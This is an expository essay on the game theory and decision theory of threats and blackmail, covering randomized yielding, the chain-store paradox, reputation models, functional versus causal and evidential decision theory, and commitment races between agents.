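If the other driver commits to going straight and Samin swerves with probability y, the other driver expects 5y − 100(1 − y). This is less than the 2 expected from agreeing to the coin toss as long as y is below about 97.1%. Samin therefore swerves 97% of the time, which gives the committed driver an expected 1.85. Samin expects about −4, whereas never swerving would guarantee −100.

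The target can yield so often in this game because the other driver would lose twenty times as much in a crash as they stand to win. With other threats, the target can't yield as often. The table shows how the same rule works for Bob when Alice demands $1,000 and the cost of pressing her button varies.

| Cost to Alice of punishing | Bob can pay just under | Bob's average loss if she threatens him anyway |
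|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% of the time | about $9,600 |
| $500 | 33% of the time | about $7,000 |
| $2,500 | 71% of the time | about $3,600 |
| $10,000 | 91% of the time | about $1,800 |

Absolute refusal would cost Bob $10,000 in every row. If a threat arrives, the random policy always costs him less, but in the original example it saves him less than a third of that loss.

Always refusing has the advantage that Bob doesn't need to know Alice's payoffs. If he pays 33% of the time and pressing the button actually costs her $450 instead of $500, threatening him earns her about $28 on average. Alice could therefore gain by exaggerating how much pressing the button would cost her. Samin advises refusing outright if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs, and otherwise yielding rarely enough to be sure that the threat isn't profitable.

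A random policy is also harder for others to learn. Someone who sees Bob pay once can't tell whether he pays a third of the time or always. If Alice has already committed herself, Bob will be tempted to pay even when he rolls a refusal, because he prefers losing $1,000 to losing $10,000. He needs a way to bind himself to the result of the roll, just as he would to a policy of always refusing.

The calculation also leaves open what would have happened without the commitment. If both drivers would have swerved, for 0 each, the target could swerve at most about 95% of the time without rewarding the commitment. Two agents who disagree about this default will therefore also disagree about how often the target may yield.

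### The chain-store paradox

The examples so far assume that threateners know Bob's policy. They could learn it by watching him refuse, but according to a well-known argument, they would learn nothing from his refusals under certain assumptions.

The argument comes from a game that the German economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain store can share the market or start a price war. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

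| What happens in a town | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The competitor enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store is in Bob's position. Sharing the market is like paying, and a price war is like refusing and bearing the punishment. A competitor that enters gains 1 if the store shares and loses 1 if the store fights, so it enters only if it thinks the store is more likely to share than to fight.

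Fighting early seems like the obvious choice for the store. In an example from *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986), the store fights the first seven competitors, and this keeps the next nine out. It earns 45 from those nine markets alone, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing all 20.

In the last town, however, the store has no later competitors to deter, so if the twentieth competitor enters, the store will share and get 2 instead of 0. The twentieth competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened before. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep the twentieth competitor out, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the store shares with each of them. Even seven price wars in a row would give the eighth competitor no reason to stay out.

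If Bob knew that exactly 20 people would threaten him, and everyone knew that he always chose the option that was less bad for him at the time, he would pay all 20 by the same argument. Refusing would hurt him more than paying and would deter nobody.

Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed players to ignore it. He thought that explaining why required a theory of the limits of human rationality. If he was right, deterrence by reputation depends on human psychology, and perfectly rational agents couldn't use it.

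One way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that there is no last town. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that if the competitors never run out and the store cares enough about the future, it can be rational for the store to fight every entry and for everyone to stay out. Endless repetition makes deterrence possible but doesn't make it likely, because it can also be rational for the store never to fight and for everyone to enter, and there are infinitely many other equilibria.

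### How a small doubt restores deterrence

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the fixed number of towns but drops the assumption that competitors are certain of the store's payoffs. In this model, the store has a small probability of being "strong", meaning it does better in the short run by fighting than by sharing. Otherwise it is "weak", like the store in Selten's game. Only the store knows whether it is strong or weak.

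A strong store always fights, so one act of sharing proves that the store is weak, and every later competitor enters. A weak store therefore has a reason to imitate a strong one while many towns remain. Competitors know this, so they expect either kind to fight and stay out. When few towns remain, a weak store has less to protect and may share, so some competitors risk entering.

The doubt can be very small. In a version where competitors enter only if they think the chance of a fight is below one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong keeps them out as long as more than ten towns remain.

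A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. A strong store is certain to fight, so by Bayes' rule (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence), each fight at least doubles the probability that the store is strong. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, nine fights are enough to raise it above one half, and after that nobody enters.

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by making competitors uncertain about something different. In their model, a price war always costs the store money in the short run, but competitors think there is a small chance that the store mechanically fights every entry. In one of their examples, competitors have good alternatives and enter only if they are at least 75% sure that the store will share. If they initially put the chance of the mechanical rule at one in a thousand, a store that always fights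 will face at most four entries, however many markets it has. At one in a million the limit is nine, and at one in a billion it is 14.

The same reasoning works for Alice's threshold of one third. Someone who threatens Bob must think the chance of a refusal is below two thirds, so each refusal multiplies the probability that he is an unconditional refuser by at least 1.5. If the threateners initially put this probability at one in a thousand, at most 17 of them will threaten him.

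However, seventeen punishments would cost Bob $170,000, as much as paying 170 demands. This is the worst case, since the early threateners may stay away if they expect him to protect his reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's main model, the store gains more by keeping one competitor out than it loses in one fight. Bob is in a weaker position, because refusing Alice costs him $9,000 more than paying her, and each threat he prevents saves him only $1,000. Kreps and Wilson find that the same basic pattern holds in such cases if enough encounters remain.

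Bob also has to care enough about those later encounters. If he gives each one 10% less weight than the one before, all the money he would save in them is worth $9,000 to him now. If he discounts them any more steeply, refusing isn't worth it, even if a single refusal would end the threats forever.

Kreps and Wilson also consider a case where both sides have a reputation to protect. A single competitor faces the same store repeatedly, and each is unsure whether the other is strong. This leads to a drawn-out game of chicken, in which a weak player has only a small chance of giving in each round and both may lose money for a long time before one does. If the store faces a series of competitors who each play only once, they have little reason to bluff, and the contest is much less severe. A target that expects many threats from different people is therefore better off than one that keeps facing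 the same threatener.

### Whether the doubt has to concern psychology

Entrants in the Kreps and Wilson model may be unsure whether the store's owner enjoys a fight, which is a doubt about psychology. Kreps and Wilson also mention doubt about the store's costs, which would deter entrants just as well. Bob, for example, might secretly have insurance that covers his savings. Refusing would then be cheaper for him than paying, and an uninsured Bob could gain by acting as if he were insured. Suspecting that he is insured could deter threateners even if they believed nothing about his pride.

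Milgrom and Roberts list several other possible sources of doubt. The store might be playing a larger game in which fighting makes sense, or it might have committed itself in advance. A group of people with different aims might make the firm's decisions, so that no single set of preferences explains them. Or the store might have miscalculated how competitors would respond. Only some of these involve a failure of reasoning, and none requires emotion.

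The doubt doesn't even have to concern the store itself. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with a store and two competitors, in which three situations are equally likely:

- The store fights automatically.
- The store would rather share, but the later competitor can't rule out that it fights automatically.
- The store would rather share, and both competitors know it.

The store knows whether it fights automatically. If it does not fight automatically, it can't tell whether the later competitor knows that. The earlier competitor knows everything. Fighting the earlier competitor costs the store 0.2, and keeping the later one out is worth 1. In half of the cases where the store would rather share, a fight misleads the later competitor into staying out, so the store gains 0.3 on average by fighting. The earlier competitor can work this out, so it stays away.

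This happens even though all three firms are rational, and even if both competitors know that the store would rather share. Deterrence works because the store's preference isn't common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Selten's argument needs common knowledge, which real agents of any kind will rarely have.

Trockel objects that these models change the game instead of explaining how reputation could work in Selten's own version. He has the store plan its response in each town without knowing whether the competitor will enter. A competitor can then believe the store is rational but doubt that it plans to share, and past fights can be evidence of its plan. However, the store can't reconsider after a competitor enters, so it is in effect committed, as Alice is by her deposit.

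Rosenthal would give up looking for an equilibrium in games like Selten's and instead have each player assign probabilities to what the others will do. A competitor that had seen seven price wars could then expect an eighth without a theory of how the store thinks. But this approach doesn't explain where the competitor's probabilities should come from.

Kreps and Wilson admit a similar weakness in their own approach. Small changes in what players are unsure about can greatly change their play, and game theory provides no rule for choosing which doubts to assume. They also have to assume that competitors treat fighting as a sign of strength. In one equilibrium that they reject as implausible, competitors take a fight as evidence that the store is weak, so even a strong store prefers to share the market. A history of refusals therefore deters only observers who interpret it as a sign of strength.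 Humans may have this interpretation in common because they know what other humans are like, while agents with very different designs might have to learn it.

Reputation also becomes less useful as agents become easier to inspect. Suppose everyone can see how Bob makes decisions, and everyone knows this. If he always takes the cheaper option at the time, they can see that he will pay the last threatener, and Selten's argument applies again. If he is disposed to refuse, they can see that too, and he doesn't need to prove it by suffering 17 punishments. But when he faces an Alice who is committed to her threat, refusing still costs him $9,000 more than paying, and it is disputed whether a rational agent would refuse.

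## What decision theories advise someone already threatened

Suppose Alice has committed to pressing her button unless Bob pays her $1,000, and Bob has received the threat and believes it. Nobody else will ever learn what he does, and he is certain that nobody will threaten him again, so refusing can't earn him a reputation. Refusing would leave him far worse off than paying.

The last possible reason to refuse is that the threat depended on a prediction of the victim's choice. Suppose Alice studied Bob before she threatened him and would have left him alone if she had expected him to refuse. Suppose also that she is usually right about people but sometimes wrong, since someone who was always right would never threaten anyone who refuses. Bob can't change her prediction now, but decision theorists disagree about whether he should take into account that she was predicting the choice he is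 about to make.

The disagreement is about what an agent should count as depending on its choice, not about fear or pride. Bob therefore can't work out what to do from "choose by consequences" alone.

### How the three theories compare acts

An agent chooses between acts by imagining what would happen after each one, weighting the possible outcomes by their probabilities, and picking the act with the best average outcome. Agents that follow causal, evidential or functional decision theory all do this, and they can all want the same things. They differ in what else they imagine changing along with the act.

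The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick first published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

When a causal agent imagines acting differently, it changes only the act and its effects. The predictor has already acted, so the contents of the closed box are the same whichever act the agent imagines, and taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. An evidential agent treats each act as evidence. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

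Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain functional decision theory with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7,336 because they are doing the same sum. A good predictor similarly has a working model of the agent. An agent following the theory therefore imagines its decision procedure giving a different output wherever anyone runs or models it, including in the predictor's model. The prediction changes with that output, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

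In symbols, let x be what the agent has observed, a an act, V the payoff and E an average. F(x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it observes x. The operator "do" sets a variable by hand and then updates only what depends on it. The three agents choose the act with the highest value of:

- **Evidential:** E(V | x, a)
- **Causal:** E(V | x, do(a))
- **Functional:** E(V | do(F(x) = a))

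The evidential and causal agents accept x as a fact before they compare acts. The functional agent instead asks what would happen if its procedure responded to x by doing a. If x is the arrival of a blackmail letter, the procedure's response may affect whether the letter comes at all.

### Mechanical Blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) illustrate this difference with a case. An artificial agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher who has read its source code can predict what it will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is sure the agent will pay.

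Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with smaller sums and call it Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She also has a computer program that will publish it unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it if she predicts that the target will pay, and it then sends the target a letter.

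The program commits her to the threat, as the deposit committed Alice. Publication would cost her a thousand times what she is asking for, so by the formula for Alice's threshold, she must be about 99.9% sure of being paid for the threat to be worth making.

A causal agent who receives the letter pays, because the program is running and paying will stop it. An evidential agent also pays, because refusing is evidence that it will lose $1,000,000, while paying is evidence that it will lose only $1,000. A functional agent compares the policy of paying with the policy of refusing. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises a payer but wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability 0.0009. The policy of paying then costs $1,000 every time, while the policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 with probability 0.0009, or $900 on average. The functional agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the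 letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes.

The comparison reverses when the error rate passes 0.1%, since 0.1% of $1,000,000 is $1,000. The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the functional agent pays, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

This threshold is again the critical risk, so a Bob who follows functional decision theory refuses if Alice wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in ten, and pays if she wrongly threatens more. The theory therefore doesn't always advise refusing.

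An evidential agent leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem but pays the blackmailer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains why, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Once the agent has seen what is in the second box, its choice gives it no further information about the contents, so it takes both. Similarly, once the blackmailer's letter has arrived, the agent knows that she expected it to pay, and refusing can't be evidence that she didn't.

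The advice therefore depends on both the agent's decision theory and when the agent decides on its answer. The table gives the answers for Mechanical Blackmail at an error rate of 0.0009.

| When the agent settles its answer | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blackmailer makes her prediction | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| After the prediction, but before the agent knows whether there is a letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
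| After the letter arrives | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

In the top row, a commitment to refuse keeps the blackmailer away, so even a causal agent commits if it can. In the middle row, the commitment comes too late to affect whether a letter is sent, but it is still good evidence that none is coming. In the bottom row, only the functional agent still gives weight to the possibility that no letter would have been sent.

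### XOR Blackmail

Another letter makes the evidential agent pay while the causal and functional agents both refuse. "XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true:

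- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she won't pay.

The letter explains all this, and she knows that it is accurate.

A homeowner who follows evidential decision theory reasons that, given the letter, she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. She would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

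Suppose 1,000 homeowners hear such a rumour and ten of them have termites. If all of them would pay, the 990 without termites get letters and pay $1,000 each, while the ten with termites get no letter. If all of them would refuse, only the ten with termites get letters. Ten houses are infested in either case, but the homeowners who pay lose $990,000 in total.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the bad news is a scandal at a company in which the agent has invested. The scandal has a 0.4% chance of happening and would cost $150 million. An evidential agent would pay $100 million in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

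A homeowner who follows causal decision theory refuses because paying can't remove termites. One who follows functional decision theory also refuses, but she considers what would happen if her decision procedure led her to pay. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending functional decision theory, explains that this might change whether she got the letter, but not whether she had termites. She gains nothing by changing when letters arrive, so she keeps her $1,000.

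Some defenders of evidential decision theory argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more from her act, so misleading correlations of this kind disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help here, because even a homeowner who expects to pay still believes, given the letter, that if she refuses, her house has termites. She would do better to choose a policy before any letter came, when her choice would not be evidence about her house and refusing would save money.

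Despite its name, XOR Blackmail involves a prediction but no threat. If the homeowner refuses, the sender does nothing to her, so he has no punishment to make credible, and refusing leaves her where she would have been if he had never written. He profits by choosing when to write, so that his letter is good news to anyone who pays. The case counts against evidential theory, at least for those who share the intuition that she should refuse, but it offers little guidance on how to answer someone like Alice. The causal agent refuses here but pays in Mechanical Blackmail, because there the payment prevents the harm.

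### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he rejects the theory. He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out. The victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting how people will react, and the victim is certain that he will never be in such a situation again.

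Schwarz thinks that the victim should obviously pay. A functional agent refuses because someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He calls the advice to refuse "insane", but admits that this isn't much of an objection to people who don't share the intuition. Neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

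The example requires a blackmailer who almost never threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If she makes that mistake once in 10,000 cases, refusing costs $100 on average, so the agent pays. Schwarz's objection stands because he can stipulate that she is as reliable as he likes, but it concerns a blackmailer who predicts far better than any human judge of character.

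Functional decision theorists usually answer that their agents do better. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a recent forum post, describes this as the original motivation for the theory, since agents who refuse to give in don't get blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz replies that whether these agents do better depends on how we measure success.

Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail notices 10,000 refusers and 10,000 payers. Nine refusers get letters and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. All the payers get letters and lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Refusers are better off by $100 on average, but among people who get a letter, payers are better off by $999,000. Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on the population average. He thinks a fairer test is to put agents in a wide range of decision problems, however those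 problems came about, and see who does best in each. Selfish causal agents generally do best on that test.

Success also depends on the environment. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. If somebody will punish functional agents and offer causal agents good options, the engineer shouldn't build a functional one. Even in a world full of blackmailers, the engineer could build a causal agent proud enough to prefer refusing, which changes what the agent wants rather than how it decides.

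Schwarz's later post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a demon who puts a million dollars in the closed box for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and nothing for people who would take only one. Everybody facing this demon takes both boxes, but those who would take only one in the original problem leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000.

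Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases like this by claiming only that functional agents do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. The demon's problem is unfair because she responds to the agent's behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the demon and Newcomb's predictor, since both reward a disposition.

Fair problems are hard to separate formally from unfair ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who owns a copy of a functional agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but a functional agent can never escape it, while a causal agent might. Yudkowsky and Soares call this intuitively unfair but say they have no formal definition that excludes it.

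A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that people reward trustworthiness all the time and that vengeful demons are rare. If so, a disposition to refuse may do well in the world as it is. But this depends on which predictors actually exist, so it wouldn't hold for every agent in every environment.

### Judging the act or the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that the policy is what counts. Causal and evidential agents would both pay to bind themselves to refuse, if they could do so before the blackmailer made her prediction. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it is also rational to do the act predictably without being bound. A theory that denies this advises agents to stop following it as soon as they can. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had become a functional agent, because such agents get more of what they want, and that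 it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

Schwarz accepts that binding oneself is useful, and has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents must be able to do it. But on his view, a person who has bound herself makes no decision when the letter comes; she carries out a plan, like an automaton. A rational person may therefore end up refusing to pay, but she can't rationally decide to refuse once she has the letter and is free to pay.

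This moves the disagreement to whether the best kind of agent to be can differ from the best thing to do. Schwarz thinks it can. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a late round in a long online debate, takes the same view and lists this question first among the points in dispute. The same gap isn't puzzling in other cases. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the moon was made of cheese, it would be good to be someone who believed it, but the belief would still be badly supported. Functional theorists answer that acts differ from beliefs because the only purpose of choosing an act is to get good results.

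*The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* defends refusal because a refuser has only a vanishingly small chance of suffering the terrible outcome. This is a good reason to adopt a policy of refusing in advance, but a weaker reply to someone who already has the letter, because for him the improbable event has happened.

The LessWrong commenter dxu tried to close this gap by questioning whether the threat has really happened. Schwarz assumes that the person reading the letter is the real victim. dxu argued that a blackmailer has to consider how the victim would respond before she threatens him, so the reader might be only the hypothetical victim whose response she is considering, and probably is if he refuses. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

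Neal (2026) makes the idea more concrete in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a defence of causal theory. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the predicted person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone facing Newcomb's boxes can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in for the original. Causal theory then supports taking one box after all.

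The same reasoning supports two answers in Mechanical Blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer simulates her target reading the letter, and both versions care about what happens to the original. If the reader expects both versions to pay, he has a 50% chance of being the original and losing $1,000,000 if he refuses, so he pays. If he expects both to refuse, the original will hardly ever get a letter, so the reader is almost certainly the simulation. He then refuses, because this causes the blackmailer to leave the original alone. Each expectation supports itself, much as the earlier threat game had one equilibrium in which the target pays and another in which it refuses. Newcomb's problem has only one answer because an original who mistakes himself for the simulation loses just $1,000.

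Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, rates a decision theory by how well people would do if somebody enforced it across a whole population, for instance through education. He also proposes a theory in which agents use a subjective model of what would happen to them under each act and choose the act that does best in that model. He shows that this theory is optimal by his measure under certain assumptions.

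A formal measure makes the comparison clearer, but it has to specify when the agent starts being held to a policy of refusing or paying. If that happens before blackmailers choose their targets, refusing gets credit for preventing blackmail letters, but if it happens after the letters have gone out, paying does better. Schwarz disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about this same choice of starting point.

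### Supposing something mathematically false

Even someone who accepts that policies are what count needs a way to work out what would follow from a different policy. Suppose a functional agent's procedure refuses to pay when it receives the letter. The procedure is a mathematical function, so paying on that input is as impossible as 6,288 and 1,048 adding up to something other than 7,336. But to compare its options, the agent has to imagine the function paying, which means reasoning from a mathematically impossible supposition.

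Schwarz objects to this because, in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent supposes that its procedure pays, it could derive that the blackmailer writes, that she doesn't write, and that she sends a round square. The agent's probabilities also may not remain consistent, since it would presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false.

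The remaining problem is how far the imagined change should spread. Suppose the procedure refuses one person's demand for $1,000 and another's for $2,000. If the agent doesn't hold the second refusal fixed when it imagines paying the $1,000, it may refuse the smaller demand because of what it imagines paying in the other case. Schwarz illustrates the problem with a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man might not exist, so he has children and is miserable. *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* calls this example unfair, because a man who followed causal decision theory, and whose father did too, would never have been born.

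Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and describe this as their theory's main drawback compared with causal theory. They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A functional agent also needs to work out only how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output. For their examples, they assume a diagram of what depends on the procedure, as causal theory assumes a diagram of causes. But researchers can discover causes by observation and experiment, and nobody has an equivalent method for discovering these dependencies.

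One way out is to avoid the impossible supposition. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose only that it is the kind of agent that pays in this situation, which could be true of some possible agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes functional theory's suppositions as "not yet mathematically well-defined". Its own agents need only ordinary probability, because they are uncertain about their own policies and treat what they do as evidence about what similar agents will do. But the paper classifies its method as a form of evidential theory that conditions on single acts, so it seems that such an agent would pay once the letter had arrived, as other evidential agents do.

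Without a theory of these dependencies, it is also unclear which real blackmailers a functional agent should refuse. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional agent takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she reasons. By the same argument, if Bob is a functional agent and Alice threatens him only because he dresses like people who usually pay, he should pay her, however accurate her method is on average.

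Neal argues that realistic predictors would use statistical patterns of roughly this kind, and that people facing them should take both boxes. If human blackmailers mostly choose targets by such signs, causal and functional theory will often agree that the target should pay. They disagree when the blackmailer has worked out how Bob thinks. Many blackmailers would judge Bob partly by his clothes and partly by what they know of his reasoning, and functional theory has no agreed way to calculate how much of such a prediction he should imagine changing.

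## Whether a threatener can be as stubborn as the target

A functional agent in Bob's position refuses Alice because she probably would not have threatened it if she had expected a refusal. Alice can remove that reason by threatening people whether or not she expects them to pay. Refusing then no longer prevents the threat and only gets Bob punished.

This symmetry objection came up in the comments on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post on whether blackmail is a fundamental concept in decision theory. One reader suggested refusing only those blackmailers who can model you accurately, then saw that blackmailers could ignore a victim's likely response when choosing whom to threaten. Once people know that blackmailers do this, refusing to pay no longer works.

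*Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the same difficulty for two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener might foresee this and give up, but it is just as plausible that the threatener will commit to punishing a refusal and that the target will foresee this and pay. Baumann finds no obvious solution even in this idealised case, and he can't tell which side would gain if both became better at prediction.

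### A game between two policies

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a policy before they meet. If Alice is responsive, she threatens Bob only if she expects him to pay, and she predicts him correctly. If she is unresponsive, she threatens him whatever she expects. Under either policy, if she threatens him and he refuses, she presses her button. Bob's policy is either to pay whenever she threatens him or always to refuse.

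| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is responsive | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Both 0 |
| Alice is unresponsive | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |

If Alice is responsive and Bob refuses, neither can gain by changing policy alone, because she would lose $500 by becoming unresponsive and he would lose $1,000 by starting to pay. The same is true if Alice is unresponsive and Bob pays, because she already has the most she can get and refusing would cost him another $9,000. So the same payoffs allow one equilibrium with no threat and another in which Alice threatens and Bob pays. If each holds out for the equilibrium they prefer, they end up in the bottom right cell, the worst outcome for both.

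Alice doesn't have to be certain to be unresponsive. Surrender is an equilibrium as long as the probability is above 10%, Bob's critical risk.

The two sides aren't perfectly symmetrical. Whatever Bob's policy is, being unresponsive never earns Alice more than being responsive, and it costs her $500 if he refuses. Game theorists call such a policy weakly dominated. If Bob were sure Alice would never choose a weakly dominated policy, he would refuse.

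However, an unresponsive Alice is trying to change Bob's policy, and the comparison leaves this out because it holds his policy fixed. It also depends on perfect prediction. If a responsive Alice fails to recognise one payer in ten, she earns an average of $900 from each payer, while threatening everybody earns her $1,000 from each.

The outcome therefore depends on who already knows the other's policy when choosing their own. Bob pays if he chooses his policy after learning that Alice is unresponsive, and Alice leaves him alone if she chooses hers after learning that he always refuses. Both have a reason to settle early, so that the other has to respond to their policy.

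### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, even malicious ones. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In the game of chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

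An agent commits "first" here if the other agent learns of that commitment before making its own. If Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, neither has committed first in this sense, and Alice will press her button when Bob refuses.

An agent that hurries to commit also knows less when it commits. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two artificial agents that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the agents meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

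The two solutions can differ widely. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide, and one of them has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about $33 to the agent with limited needs and $67 to the other. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands total $117.

Everyone would benefit if all agents learned more before committing, but each agent gains by committing before the others do. Kokotajlo accepts that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. He doubts that this will be true of machines, partly because changing a program is easier than sincerely swearing lifelong revenge. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. If he is right, human weakness of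 will offers some protection against races to commit first, though he isn't certain that these races are a serious problem.

One reply is that only a foolish agent gives in because someone else committed first. If someone demands $6 out of $10, the other player can follow Yudkowsky's rule, so the demand earns no more than an even split, however early it was made. But this assumes that the demander will adapt to the rule. They could instead punish anyone who thinks $5 is fair, hoping to change people's idea of fairness. Each side would then be trying to shape the other's incentives, and it isn't clear why either should adapt.

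Another reply is that an agent can refuse to find out whether the other side has committed. If one driver in a game of chicken wears a blindfold, the other gains nothing by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. Baumann similarly suggests that an updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything, might ignore evidence that a threat is credible. But a blindfold prevents a threat only if the threatener knows about it before committing, so it is another commitment that has to come first.

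It doesn't help much either if both agents are very good at choosing. In an interview with Filan, who hosts an AI research podcast, Caspar Oesterheld points out that an agent can be extremely good at responding to others and still end up in a bad equilibrium. People partly get around this with conventions that have survived because they worked, such as which side to take when passing someone on the street. Agents that can read each other's code have more ways to reach a good equilibrium, but they often also have more equilibria to choose from.

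### Who wins when one side commits or predicts first

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study agents that can make irrevocable commitments and make them depend on what others commit to. Smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) make this possible because anyone can read them and their creators can't stop them.

In their simplest example, one player has a coin and decides whether to give it to the other, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because the other player wouldn't destroy everything over it. If she can commit to annihilation unless she gets the coin, the owner hands it over. If the owner could commit first to keeping it, he would keep it.

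A commitment can also depend on what the other side commits to. A new British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", secret orders telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate can deter an attack if the enemy might know about it. But Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy whose spies will read the letter and who has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister orders retaliation, so writing that order would cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

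Alice could do the same to Bob by committing to destroy his savings if he ever adopts a policy of refusal. If he hears about this in time, he will not adopt one. The argument that any agent would, if it could, bind itself to refuse therefore holds only if nobody has already committed to punishing the agent severely enough to deter it from doing so.

Landis and Schwartzbach find that committing first is generally an advantage, but not in every game. They call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibria stay the same when players can make commitments in any order. They compare two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, the seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute a delivery that did arrive, and the buyer loses a deposit as a result. The other scheme is resilient. An institution's designers can therefore sometimes remove the advantage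 of committing first, though checking whether they have succeeded is computationally intractable in general.

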